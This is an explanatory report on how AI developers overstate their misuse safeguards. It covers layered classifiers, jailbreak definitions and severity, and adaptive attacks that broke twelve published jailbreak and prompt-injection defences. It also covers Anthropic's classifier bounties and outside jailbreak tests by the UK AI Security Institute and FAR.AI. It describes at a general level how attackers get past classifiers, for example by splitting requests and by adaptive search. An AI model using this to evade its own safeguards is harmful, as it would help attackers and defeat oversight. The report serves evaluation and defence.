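# Overstated claims about AI misuse safeguards: how they mislead, the legal exposure, and honest alternatives

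## What safeguards do, and when a claim about them misleads

Misuse safeguards are measures that AI developers take to stop people from using their models to cause harm. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google and others build several into the products they sell, because a model that can help a security engineer or a biologist can also help a criminal. These companies describe their safeguards in launch announcements, sales material, investor documents and system cards, which are reports published with a model that cover its abilities, tests and safeguards. Meanwhile, researchers and hobbyists keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards.

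An overclaim about safeguards is a statement that conveys more protection than the speaker's evidence supports, even if it is literally true. Consumer protection law, securities law and some newer AI laws cover only some overclaims. Because of how safeguards work, no developer can truthfully promise that a capable model is proof against misuse, which makes honest wording harder than it looks.

### One request and the layers it meets

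Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer's full series of barriers to misuse, and commercial systems follow much the same plan.

The request first goes through an input classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. In Clymer and colleagues' design, it runs on every request, immediately rejects the harmful ones and logs the incident. Some products do not reject flagged requests outright. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system passes it to a weaker model, Claude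 Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

If the classifier lets the request through, the model may still refuse because of its refusal training. During development, people, or other AI systems working from written principles, rate the model's answers, and the training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer, including refusals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's Gemini models, describes such training as the first line of defence and as "not yet sufficiently robust to prevent all misuse". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats the reliability of refusal training as an open question. If the model does answer, an output classifier reviews the question and answer together and can still block the answer.

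Monitoring happens later and covers many exchanges at once. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarises individual exchanges, then analyses the summaries together for misuse that no single exchange reveals. Someone who asks for ransomware in twenty innocent-looking pieces might pass every check on single messages but still stand out in this analysis. The imaginary developer in the safety case responds to misuse by suspending the account, then warning the user, then banning the account, and uses identity checks to make a new one hard to open. A human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Monitoring and bans can cut an attack short, but the attacker keeps any answers already received.

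Developers stack these layers because each one misses some harmful requests, a strategy known as defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a government-backed expert review, illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in the next. Three layers that each miss one harmful request in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if they fail independently, but still one in ten if they all miss the same requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports the finding in its title, which suggests that the layers' misses overlap. A customer can't tell from the phrase "multiple layers of protection" how much a product's layers overlap in this way.

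### Where a jailbreak enters

A jailbreak can get past any one layer of safeguards. Rewording may hide a request's purpose from the input classifier, a false context may lead the model to drop its refusal, and an answer in an unusual form may pass the output classifier. Beating one layer does not disable the others, so people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced that a prompt had jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak and pointed to its classifiers, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In such a dispute, each side may be accurately describing a different layer.

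Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. Because of the margin, the system also refuses some reasonable requests from legitimate users.

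Definitions of "universal jailbreak" vary, so what it means when testers report finding none depends on the definition they used. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy method that takes any question and gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. A technique that worked on nine topics in ten, or on all of them but with worse answers, would not meet that definition but could easily meet a looser one.

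The severity of a jailbreak depends on more than its breadth. Anthropic's early draft of a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks scores four things: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools (the uplift), how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. In one of the company's examples, a jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could then find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed scale, so a developer that calls a jailbreak "minor" is, for now, applying its own standard.

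### Why developers do not promise full robustness

Anthropic wrote in its June post that "it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. Anthropic's June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the same is probably true for every provider.

Safeguards are difficult to build partly because users can type anything, while training and testing cover a finite number of examples. An attacker needs only one phrasing that these didn't cover. Many requests are also dual use. Defenders look for flaws in programs every day, and attackers begin the same way. The difference is who is asking and with whose permission, which the text of a request may not show. A classifier strict enough to stop every attacker would stop defenders too, so the developer has to choose a setting that lets some attackers through and blocks some defenders.

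Attackers adapt as well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5 in 2025, Davies said that a UK AI Security Institute team, which attacks models in cooperation with the leading developers, had broken every model it had tried. Breaking one took about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies credited the improvement to deliberate investment by the companies and expected attacks to grow more sophisticated in response.

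Developers have an interest in saying that perfect safeguards are impossible, because it excuses the next failure. The claim is credible mainly because people paid to break the models report the same thing. Imperfect safeguards still differ in strength, and whether one takes ten minutes or seven hours to break could decide whether a casual criminal gives up. A developer can honestly describe how much effort an attack takes, and Clymer and colleagues build their method on that measure. They plot the hours that testers spend evading safeguards against the number of harmful requests the testers get answered, then estimate how many real attackers would persist that long.

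### Five kinds of claim

Few public statements take that form, and most fall into one of five kinds. The examples below are about an invented assistant called Tarn, with real statements included for comparison.

An absolute claim, such as "Tarn cannot be used to write malware", rules the harm out. This could be true because Tarn is too weak to write malware. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats a model that lacks a dangerous ability separately from one that has the ability and relies on safeguards, but the claim about Tarn does not distinguish between them. The claim could also be true of the consumer app, which runs classifiers, and false of the version that programmers access directly, which does not. Nobody has evidence to support the unqualified claim for a capable model. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must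 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero".

A claim like "Tarn refuses 99% of harmful requests" seems authoritative because it gives a number, but that number depends on which requests the developer tested and how it graded the answers. If the developer wrote a thousand blunt requests and sent each one once, the figure describes people who ask openly and give up at the first refusal. A determined attacker disguises requests and keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. A developer who counts half-helpful answers as refusals will also report a higher refusal rate than one who doesn't.

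After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic wrote in its June post that a new classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. Shortening this to "blocks over 99% of jailbreaks" would make the claim unsupported, because the figure covers only one technique. Help Net Security repeated another figure from the launch, that the safeguards activate in less than 5% of sessions. That figure reflects inconvenience to users and doesn't show how many attacks get through.

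"Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in Tarn" reports the result of red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. How informative that result is depends on the attackers. Clymer and colleagues ask for testers who are on average more competent than the novice criminals they stand in for, with comparable resources and a real incentive to succeed. But a developer could truthfully make the same claim if two contractors had spent only an afternoon trying, or if a strong team had found a dozen narrow jailbreaks, including one for ransomware, that the developer didn't disclose.

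A narrow test can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Davies said that one model held out for about five hours on a narrow set of biological requests and for about ten minutes on other harmful topics. A developer could quote only the five hours without saying anything false. A reported result can also go out of date, since it may stay on a website long after somebody has broken the model. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic wrote that no tester had "yet" found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 and that someone would probably find one eventually. This is more careful than the claim about Tarn, though it still leaves open how good the testers were.

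A comparative claim depends on its baseline. "Tarn 4 has our strongest safeguards yet" would be true even of weak safeguards if Tarn 3 had almost none. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with "our strongest set of safeguards to date". In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described that model's safeguards as "our most robust yet", and in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presented GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor. These claims may well be accurate. The September overview lists the types of test behind the comparison, but it gives no rate and refers readers to the full system card. It also reports that Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's Critical level of cyber capability. Astra's safeguards therefore have to contain more dangerous capabilities, and the comparison alone doesn't show whether the remaining risk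 rose or fell.

A company can have its best safeguards so far and still judge them inadequate. In the November essay, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it believes more capable models require.

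A process claim, such as "Experts spent thousands of hours testing Tarn", is the easiest kind to make true. It reports effort and leaves out the outcome. The experts may have broken Tarn in the third hour, or tested a version that the developer later changed. In June, Anthropic cited "thousands of hours in total" of red-teaming by the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff. It gave results next to the figure. Customers who saw an advertisement that gave only the hours couldn't judge how well Tarn had held up. It would be far more useful to report how long testers took to break Tarn for the first time.

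### Overclaims, lies and mistakes

Whether a statement is an overclaim depends on the evidence behind it, so the same words can be an overclaim in one case and an honest error in another. Take the sentence "No tester has found a universal jailbreak in Tarn." It is a lie if the developer has a tester's report of one on file and publishes the sentence to hide it. Now suppose that a competent team searched hard and found nothing, but one outside tester had succeeded the week before and told nobody. The sentence is false, but it is an honest error and not an overclaim, because the evidence at the time supported it. It becomes an overclaim if the developer learns of the jailbreak and leaves the sentence up.

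If the developer tested only during that free afternoon and put the sentence under the heading "Proven secure", it has overclaimed even if no universal jailbreak exists, because so short a test could not have proved it.

A half-truth is true but misleads by what it leaves out, like the test report that omits the dozen narrow jailbreaks. Every summary leaves something out, and Amodei admitted in a September 2026 essay that this applies to Anthropic's own model cards and risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An omission turns a summary into a half-truth when the missing fact would change the reader's impression.

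Puffery is praise too vague for anyone to test or for a reasonable person to rely on, such as "At Tarn, safety comes first." Context can affect whether a claim is puffery. "Industry-leading safeguards" is vague on a poster, but much less so beside a chart of attack success rates (the share of attack attempts in a test that obtain the blocked output). The law has its own tests for these distinctions, and US advertising law generally does not require an intent to deceive.

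### Who relies on the claims

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company has started to give outside evaluators employee-like access instead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) objects that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about the loss of human control over AI, but the objection also applies to most of the misuse claims quoted above.

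A false impression harms each audience differently. Users take risks, such as with their children's access or their own photographs, that an accurate warning would have led them to avoid. Business customers build the model into their own products, then answer to their clients for the harm or lose the service overnight, as every Fable 5 customer did on June 12. Investors pay too much for a company that may face lawsuits or a forced withdrawal, and they do act on safety news. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the announcement of its November pause. Regulators leave a model on the market that they would otherwise have restricted, or hold back rules that the evidence would have justified.

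## Test results that did not last: twelve published defences and Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

A safeguard that withstands particular attackers in a test can still fail against a stronger one. In October 2025, fourteen researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in which they attacked twelve recent defences for language models. The makers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers broke all twelve, most of them with success rates above 90%.

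### The twelve defences

Two of the twelve defences guard against jailbreaks. The other ten guard mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read while working for a user. The user is usually the victim, so these ten are not misuse safeguards in the narrow sense. But researchers test both kinds in much the same way, and the tests had the same faults.

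Three of the defences change the text the model reads. Spotlighting marks outside text so the model can tell it apart from its real instructions. Its developers at Microsoft reported in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) that it cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) adds a computer-optimised string that steers the model toward refusing. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) reported attack success rates of 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama-2.

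Three more defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model itself on examples of attacks. The appendix of *StruQ* (2024) reports a 0% attack success rate on six hand-written attacks for the best training mixes, but also shows examples of an automated attack that succeeded. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2%. Another four (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters that classify inputs or outputs.

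The last two defences depend on something the attacker does not know. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and treats a failure as a sign that the text has hijacked the model. *DataSentinel* (2025) reports miss rates at or near zero. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action, the instruction probably came from the outside text. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average attack success rate of 0.24% on GPT-4o.

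All these developers relied largely on static tests, which replay known attacks, or on general-purpose automated attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in each case.

| Type | Defence | Static or weaker attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
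| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 0% | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 8% | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 62% | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | 0% | over 80% |
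| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% |

Most of the third column comes from Nasr and colleagues' reruns of a standard attack, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it differs from what the developers first reported. Changing only the model and test set raised Spotlighting's figure from below 2% to 28%. The weaker-attack figures for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel come from the study's chart, which Willison (2025) describes in a blog post, *New prompt injection papers*.

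The results for GPT-5 Mini show how little a static test can reveal. Even with no defence added, the stock attack failed every time against this model, while the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. A company could have added any of the filters to GPT-5 Mini, run the static test and truthfully advertised a 0% attack success rate, although the filter contributed nothing to it. Some defences helped a little. Spotlighting cut the adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini to 47%. PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

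### People against the defences

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Competitors beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the best individual who tried them all succeeded in 75%.

The success rate per submission was often tiny. When MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. With Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, 0.2% or 0.3% succeeded, depending on the reasoning setting. A vendor could accurately quote any of these low rates for a defence that contestants had beaten.

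The success rate also depends on who takes part. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it, but Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model that much weaker. Many submissions in an open contest come from beginners or from people sending the same thing repeatedly, and these submissions can lower the success rate without making the defence any safer.

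### What the first tests missed

Hines and colleagues tested Spotlighting on 1,000 documents, each containing a variation of one simple attack, an instruction to reply with a single keyword. They chose this attack because its success was easy to check. They advised readers to look at relative differences between success rates, and warned that an attacker who learned the system's instructions could easily defeat the simplest version of Spotlighting. In their abstract, they call Spotlighting "a robust defense" and omit both cautions.

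Other teams had similar problems. Zhu and colleagues tested MELON against four fixed attack patterns. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) used static attacks to choose its settings. If a developer tunes a defence on known attacks and then tests it on similar ones, a good score mainly shows that the defence recognises that family of attacks, and real attackers have good reason to try others.

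Some of the developers had tried to allow for this. Zhou and colleagues described RPO as "resistant to adaptive attacks" because they had optimised it against whichever jailbreak in a set worked best with the defence in place. But the set contained only known methods, and Nasr and colleagues went beyond it. A claim of adaptive testing therefore needs as much checking as a claim of red-teaming. *ROPE* (2026), a defence paper from August 2026, improves on earlier practice by testing several of the same twelve defences with an adaptive attack called AutoDojo. But AutoDojo succeeded only 52.5% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with no defence at all, while Nasr and colleagues' search reached 75% to 100% on the undefended models they tried. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a low success rate for a weak adaptive attack may still be little evidence of how a defence would perform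 against a strong one.

Even a mathematical proof can mislead if an attacker can break its assumptions. The title of the MELON paper describes the defence as "provable". The proof covers an extended version that averages the scores of *n* detectors and raises an alarm above a threshold θ. If attacks have an average score μ above θ, the chance of missing one is at most exp(−2*n*(μ − θ)²), which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. This bound assumes that the detectors err independently. It also doesn't cover attacks whose average score is below θ, which are the attacks an adaptive attacker looks for.

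Nasr and colleagues' figures have limits. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, access to the filter's confidence score. They were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need. They also tested the defences one at a time and mostly outside real products. In a real product, the company might have noticed hundreds of suspicious requests and closed the account. Their 99% success rate against Spotlighting therefore shows that the original figure of below 2% could not support a claim about determined attackers, but it is not an estimate of how often real attacks on a product using Spotlighting would succeed.

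### What static tests are good for

Static tests are still useful for detecting changes that accidentally make a safeguard worse. A developer can replay the same attacks after every update, cheaply and in minutes, and investigate if more of them succeed. Human testers are too slow for this, and their skill varies from one round to the next. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 stored exchanges to compare classifier designs, and paid people to attack the complete systems. Static tests can also expose a bad safeguard, since one that fails against last year's published attacks is clearly not ready. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a safeguard is good, and weaker still once the developer has trained on those attacks.

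### Anthropic's claim and its update

Constitutional Classifiers are input and output classifiers that Anthropic trains on examples written by a model from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The company announced them on February 3, 2025, with results from two versions of the system.

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack the first version, a prototype. About 183 of them were active. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, but nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. The prototype was impractical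 because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

The second version was practical, but at the time of the announcement it had faced only automated tests. Anthropic's announcement post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. The post reports the two versions' results separately. A salesperson who wrote that the classifiers "withstood 3,000 hours of attacks with almost no extra refusals" would have combined the first version's attack testing with the second version's refusal rate, describing a system that nobody had tested.

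Willison objected at the time that the bounty ignored partial jailbreaks, which Willison thought would also have shown worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues counted only universal jailbreaks because, they argued, a novice needs reliable, detailed answers to nearly every step of a complex process, so an attack that unlocks three steps gives limited help. This makes sense for making a chemical weapon, but a narrow jailbreak is enough for a harm that takes a single answer.

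On the day of the announcement, Anthropic also invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over the next week, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

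Anthropic published these results on February 13, on the same page as the original claim. It also explained two ways the challenge differed from real use, both of which helped the participants. Participants got feedback on their progress from an automatic grader, which a real attacker would not have, and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week.

Anthropic's original claim was not an overclaim when it was made, because the company described the test and its limits, and wrote that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak". The sentence about the bounty is still literally true, because the public challenge used a different set-up. But anyone who repeated it after February 13, ten days after the original claim, as evidence for Constitutional Classifiers in general would have been telling a half-truth if they didn't mention the challenge. Anthropic kept looking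 for failures and, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), moved its testers in May to a new programme for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues first re-examined a system of the older design. In 695,000 queries, testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities, including four universal jailbreaks that took an average of 27 hours to discover. A vulnerability counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The old classifiers checked questions and answers separately, and attackers had learned to make each look harmless on its own.

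The successor runs a check on the model's internal activity during every exchange, which takes very little compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier that reads the question and answer together. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on this system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so this time the version that testers attacked was also practical to use.

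In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, but when they report their result, they require it to work on all eight. The one serious vulnerability worked on at least six, so it could count as universal under the footnote's definition.

Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version of the system either. But according to another footnote, expert testers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. It would therefore have been false to claim, based on the programme's result, that no universal jailbreak existed for that version. Government institutes and independent testers have also attacked various versions of the classifiers.

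### How much a clean result allows

If attempts against a safeguard are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that remains plausible after *n* failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, that is about 3/*n*. A developer who sees no successes in 1,000 attempts can therefore say that the success rate is probably below 0.3%, but not that it is zero. At 0.3%, a million harmful requests would produce 3,000 successes.

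An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. At the 4.4% rate that Anthropic measured in its automated tests, reaching 95% would take 67 attempts.

Together, the two calculations make the GPT-5 Mini result less surprising. Nasr and colleagues used a set of 80 cases, and no successes in 80 still allows a success rate of about 3.75% per attempt. Their adaptive search needed a median of 58 attempts when it succeeded against the undefended model. At a 3.75% rate, that many attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success.

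By the same reasoning, the absence of a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's 2026 result is, by itself, weak evidence that the successor is stronger than the older design, which had four in 695,000 queries. If the successor were no better, 198,000 attempts would still turn up no universal jailbreaks about 32% of the time, and at most one serious vulnerability about 12% of the time. The successor is probably stronger, and the lower rate supports that.

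In practice attempts are not independent, and the errors run in both directions.

Similar test cases make a safeguard look safer than it is. A thousand variations of one attack, as in the Spotlighting test, may provide little more information than a few dozen different attacks, so the true upper bound is higher than 3/1,000. Adaptive attackers also improve with practice, so their chance of success rises faster than the formula predicts. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, others may succeed on their first try.

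Differences between questions can make the formula too pessimistic. In the 2025 bounty, participants got an answer to the hardest question in only four reports and to the easiest in more than 30. If 10% of attempts succeed on one question in ten and none succeed on the other nine, the average success rate is still 1%. But an attacker who needs the answer to one randomly chosen question has about a 10% chance of getting it in 300 attempts, rather than the 95% the formula gives. An attacker who needs only one of the ten answers, no matter which, will almost certainly succeed.

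Account bans also lower the risk by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer closes an account after 20 attempts, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding before the ban. But with fifteen accounts, the attacker is back to 300 attempts and a 95% chance, so the benefit of bans depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

For harms that take many steps, assuming the steps are independent can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Sharma and colleagues estimated the protection their prototype gave using a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative and acknowledge the assumption. The assumption fails if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because the method that gets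 the first answer can also get the other nine.

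## What outside testers found: the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI

In its tests of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic chose the questions, recruited the attackers and judged the answers. Two outside organisations have tested several companies' safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks models in cooperation with their developers and records how long its experts need to succeed. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, attacks models through the paid API that programmers use and estimates what it costs to find a jailbreak.

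### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of testing. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The time this took varied widely. Davies's figures of ten minutes and seven hours in the 2025 talk apparently come from AISI's comparison of two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier model with a publicly known attack but had to develop a new one for the later model, which took about 40 times as much effort.

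The comparison covers only requests for help with biological misuse, which AISI calls one of the most heavily defended domains. AISI did not name the models or say whether one company made both, so the figure doesn't measure any particular developer's improvement. It doesn't describe the typical model either, because AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. The seven hours is how long a specialist needed, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

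The ratio is also imprecise, because it comes from one evaluation of each model and search times depend partly on luck. If search times follow an exponential distribution, as waiting times for a random event do, a measured ratio of 42 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. Experts' search times probably vary less than that, which would narrow the range. The change in the kind of attack is firmer evidence of progress, because an expert had to invent the attack that broke the second model, whereas anyone could have looked up the one that broke the first.

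AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on a standard capability test and their resistance to attacks from a public competition, though customers might expect more capable models to be harder to break. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort a company puts into them. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

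### OpenAI's models in 2026

AISI's next published jailbreak time is for cyber misuse. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model in April 2026, according to OpenAI's system card. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acts as an agent. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described what seems to be the same result as coaxing the chatbot into giving "hacking tips", which makes it sound much narrower than it was.

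OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't confirm that the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. In the next paragraph of the system card, OpenAI wrote that in separate campaigns by other outside testers, "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns were blocked" at launch. That sentence doesn't cover AISI's jailbreak. Readers of the card could see this because the two results appear one after the other, but a salesperson who quoted only the second would mislead customers by leaving out AISI's result.

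AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds before its July launch, while OpenAI repaired the weaknesses AISI reported. OpenAI disclosed that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

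Those hours are not an estimate of how long a criminal would need, because OpenAI gave AISI information that real attackers don't get: the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the AI system that reviews conversations, and immediate notice of how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. The published times also can't show whether safeguards became stronger or weaker after 2025, since the seven hours were for biology, the six hours were for cyber, and "within hours" is too vague to compare with either.

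### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks against models from competing companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. AI models generated the requests, and the researchers screened them. The researchers first tried every attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

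The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the red-teamer's 500 attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6.

A test with plain requests would have hidden most of this difference. In chemistry and explosives, every model refused almost every request made without a jailbreak. A developer using such a test could have reported nearly the same refusal rate for Grok 4.5 as for Fable 5.

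Timm and colleagues calculated costs in two ways. First, they divided what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gave $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Second, they estimated what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, which is the figure shown in the table. They assumed the attacker tries one attack at a time, drops any that fail a quick check on eight requests, and runs the rest on about a hundred. They also adjusted for near-identical jailbreaks, since ten versions of one trick exploit the same weakness.

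| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

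The two methods even give different answers about where Grok is weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the average, which is lowest for cyber, at $24. In the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. Both methods count only model usage charges and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so neither gives the price for a beginner without them.

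The testers' announcement also overstates the paper's findings. It states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested". In the paper, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,200 is a lower bound. If attacks of this kind include a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol, an attacker using FAR.AI's method would probably need to spend at least that much to find it. The figure comes from the same 3/*n* reasoning that limits what we can conclude from any run of failures, so it depends partly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. Ten times as many failures would have raised the bound about tenfold for the same models.

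Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would have taken too many resources. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard is therefore a static test, like the ones the twelve published defences passed before Nasr and colleagues broke those defences.

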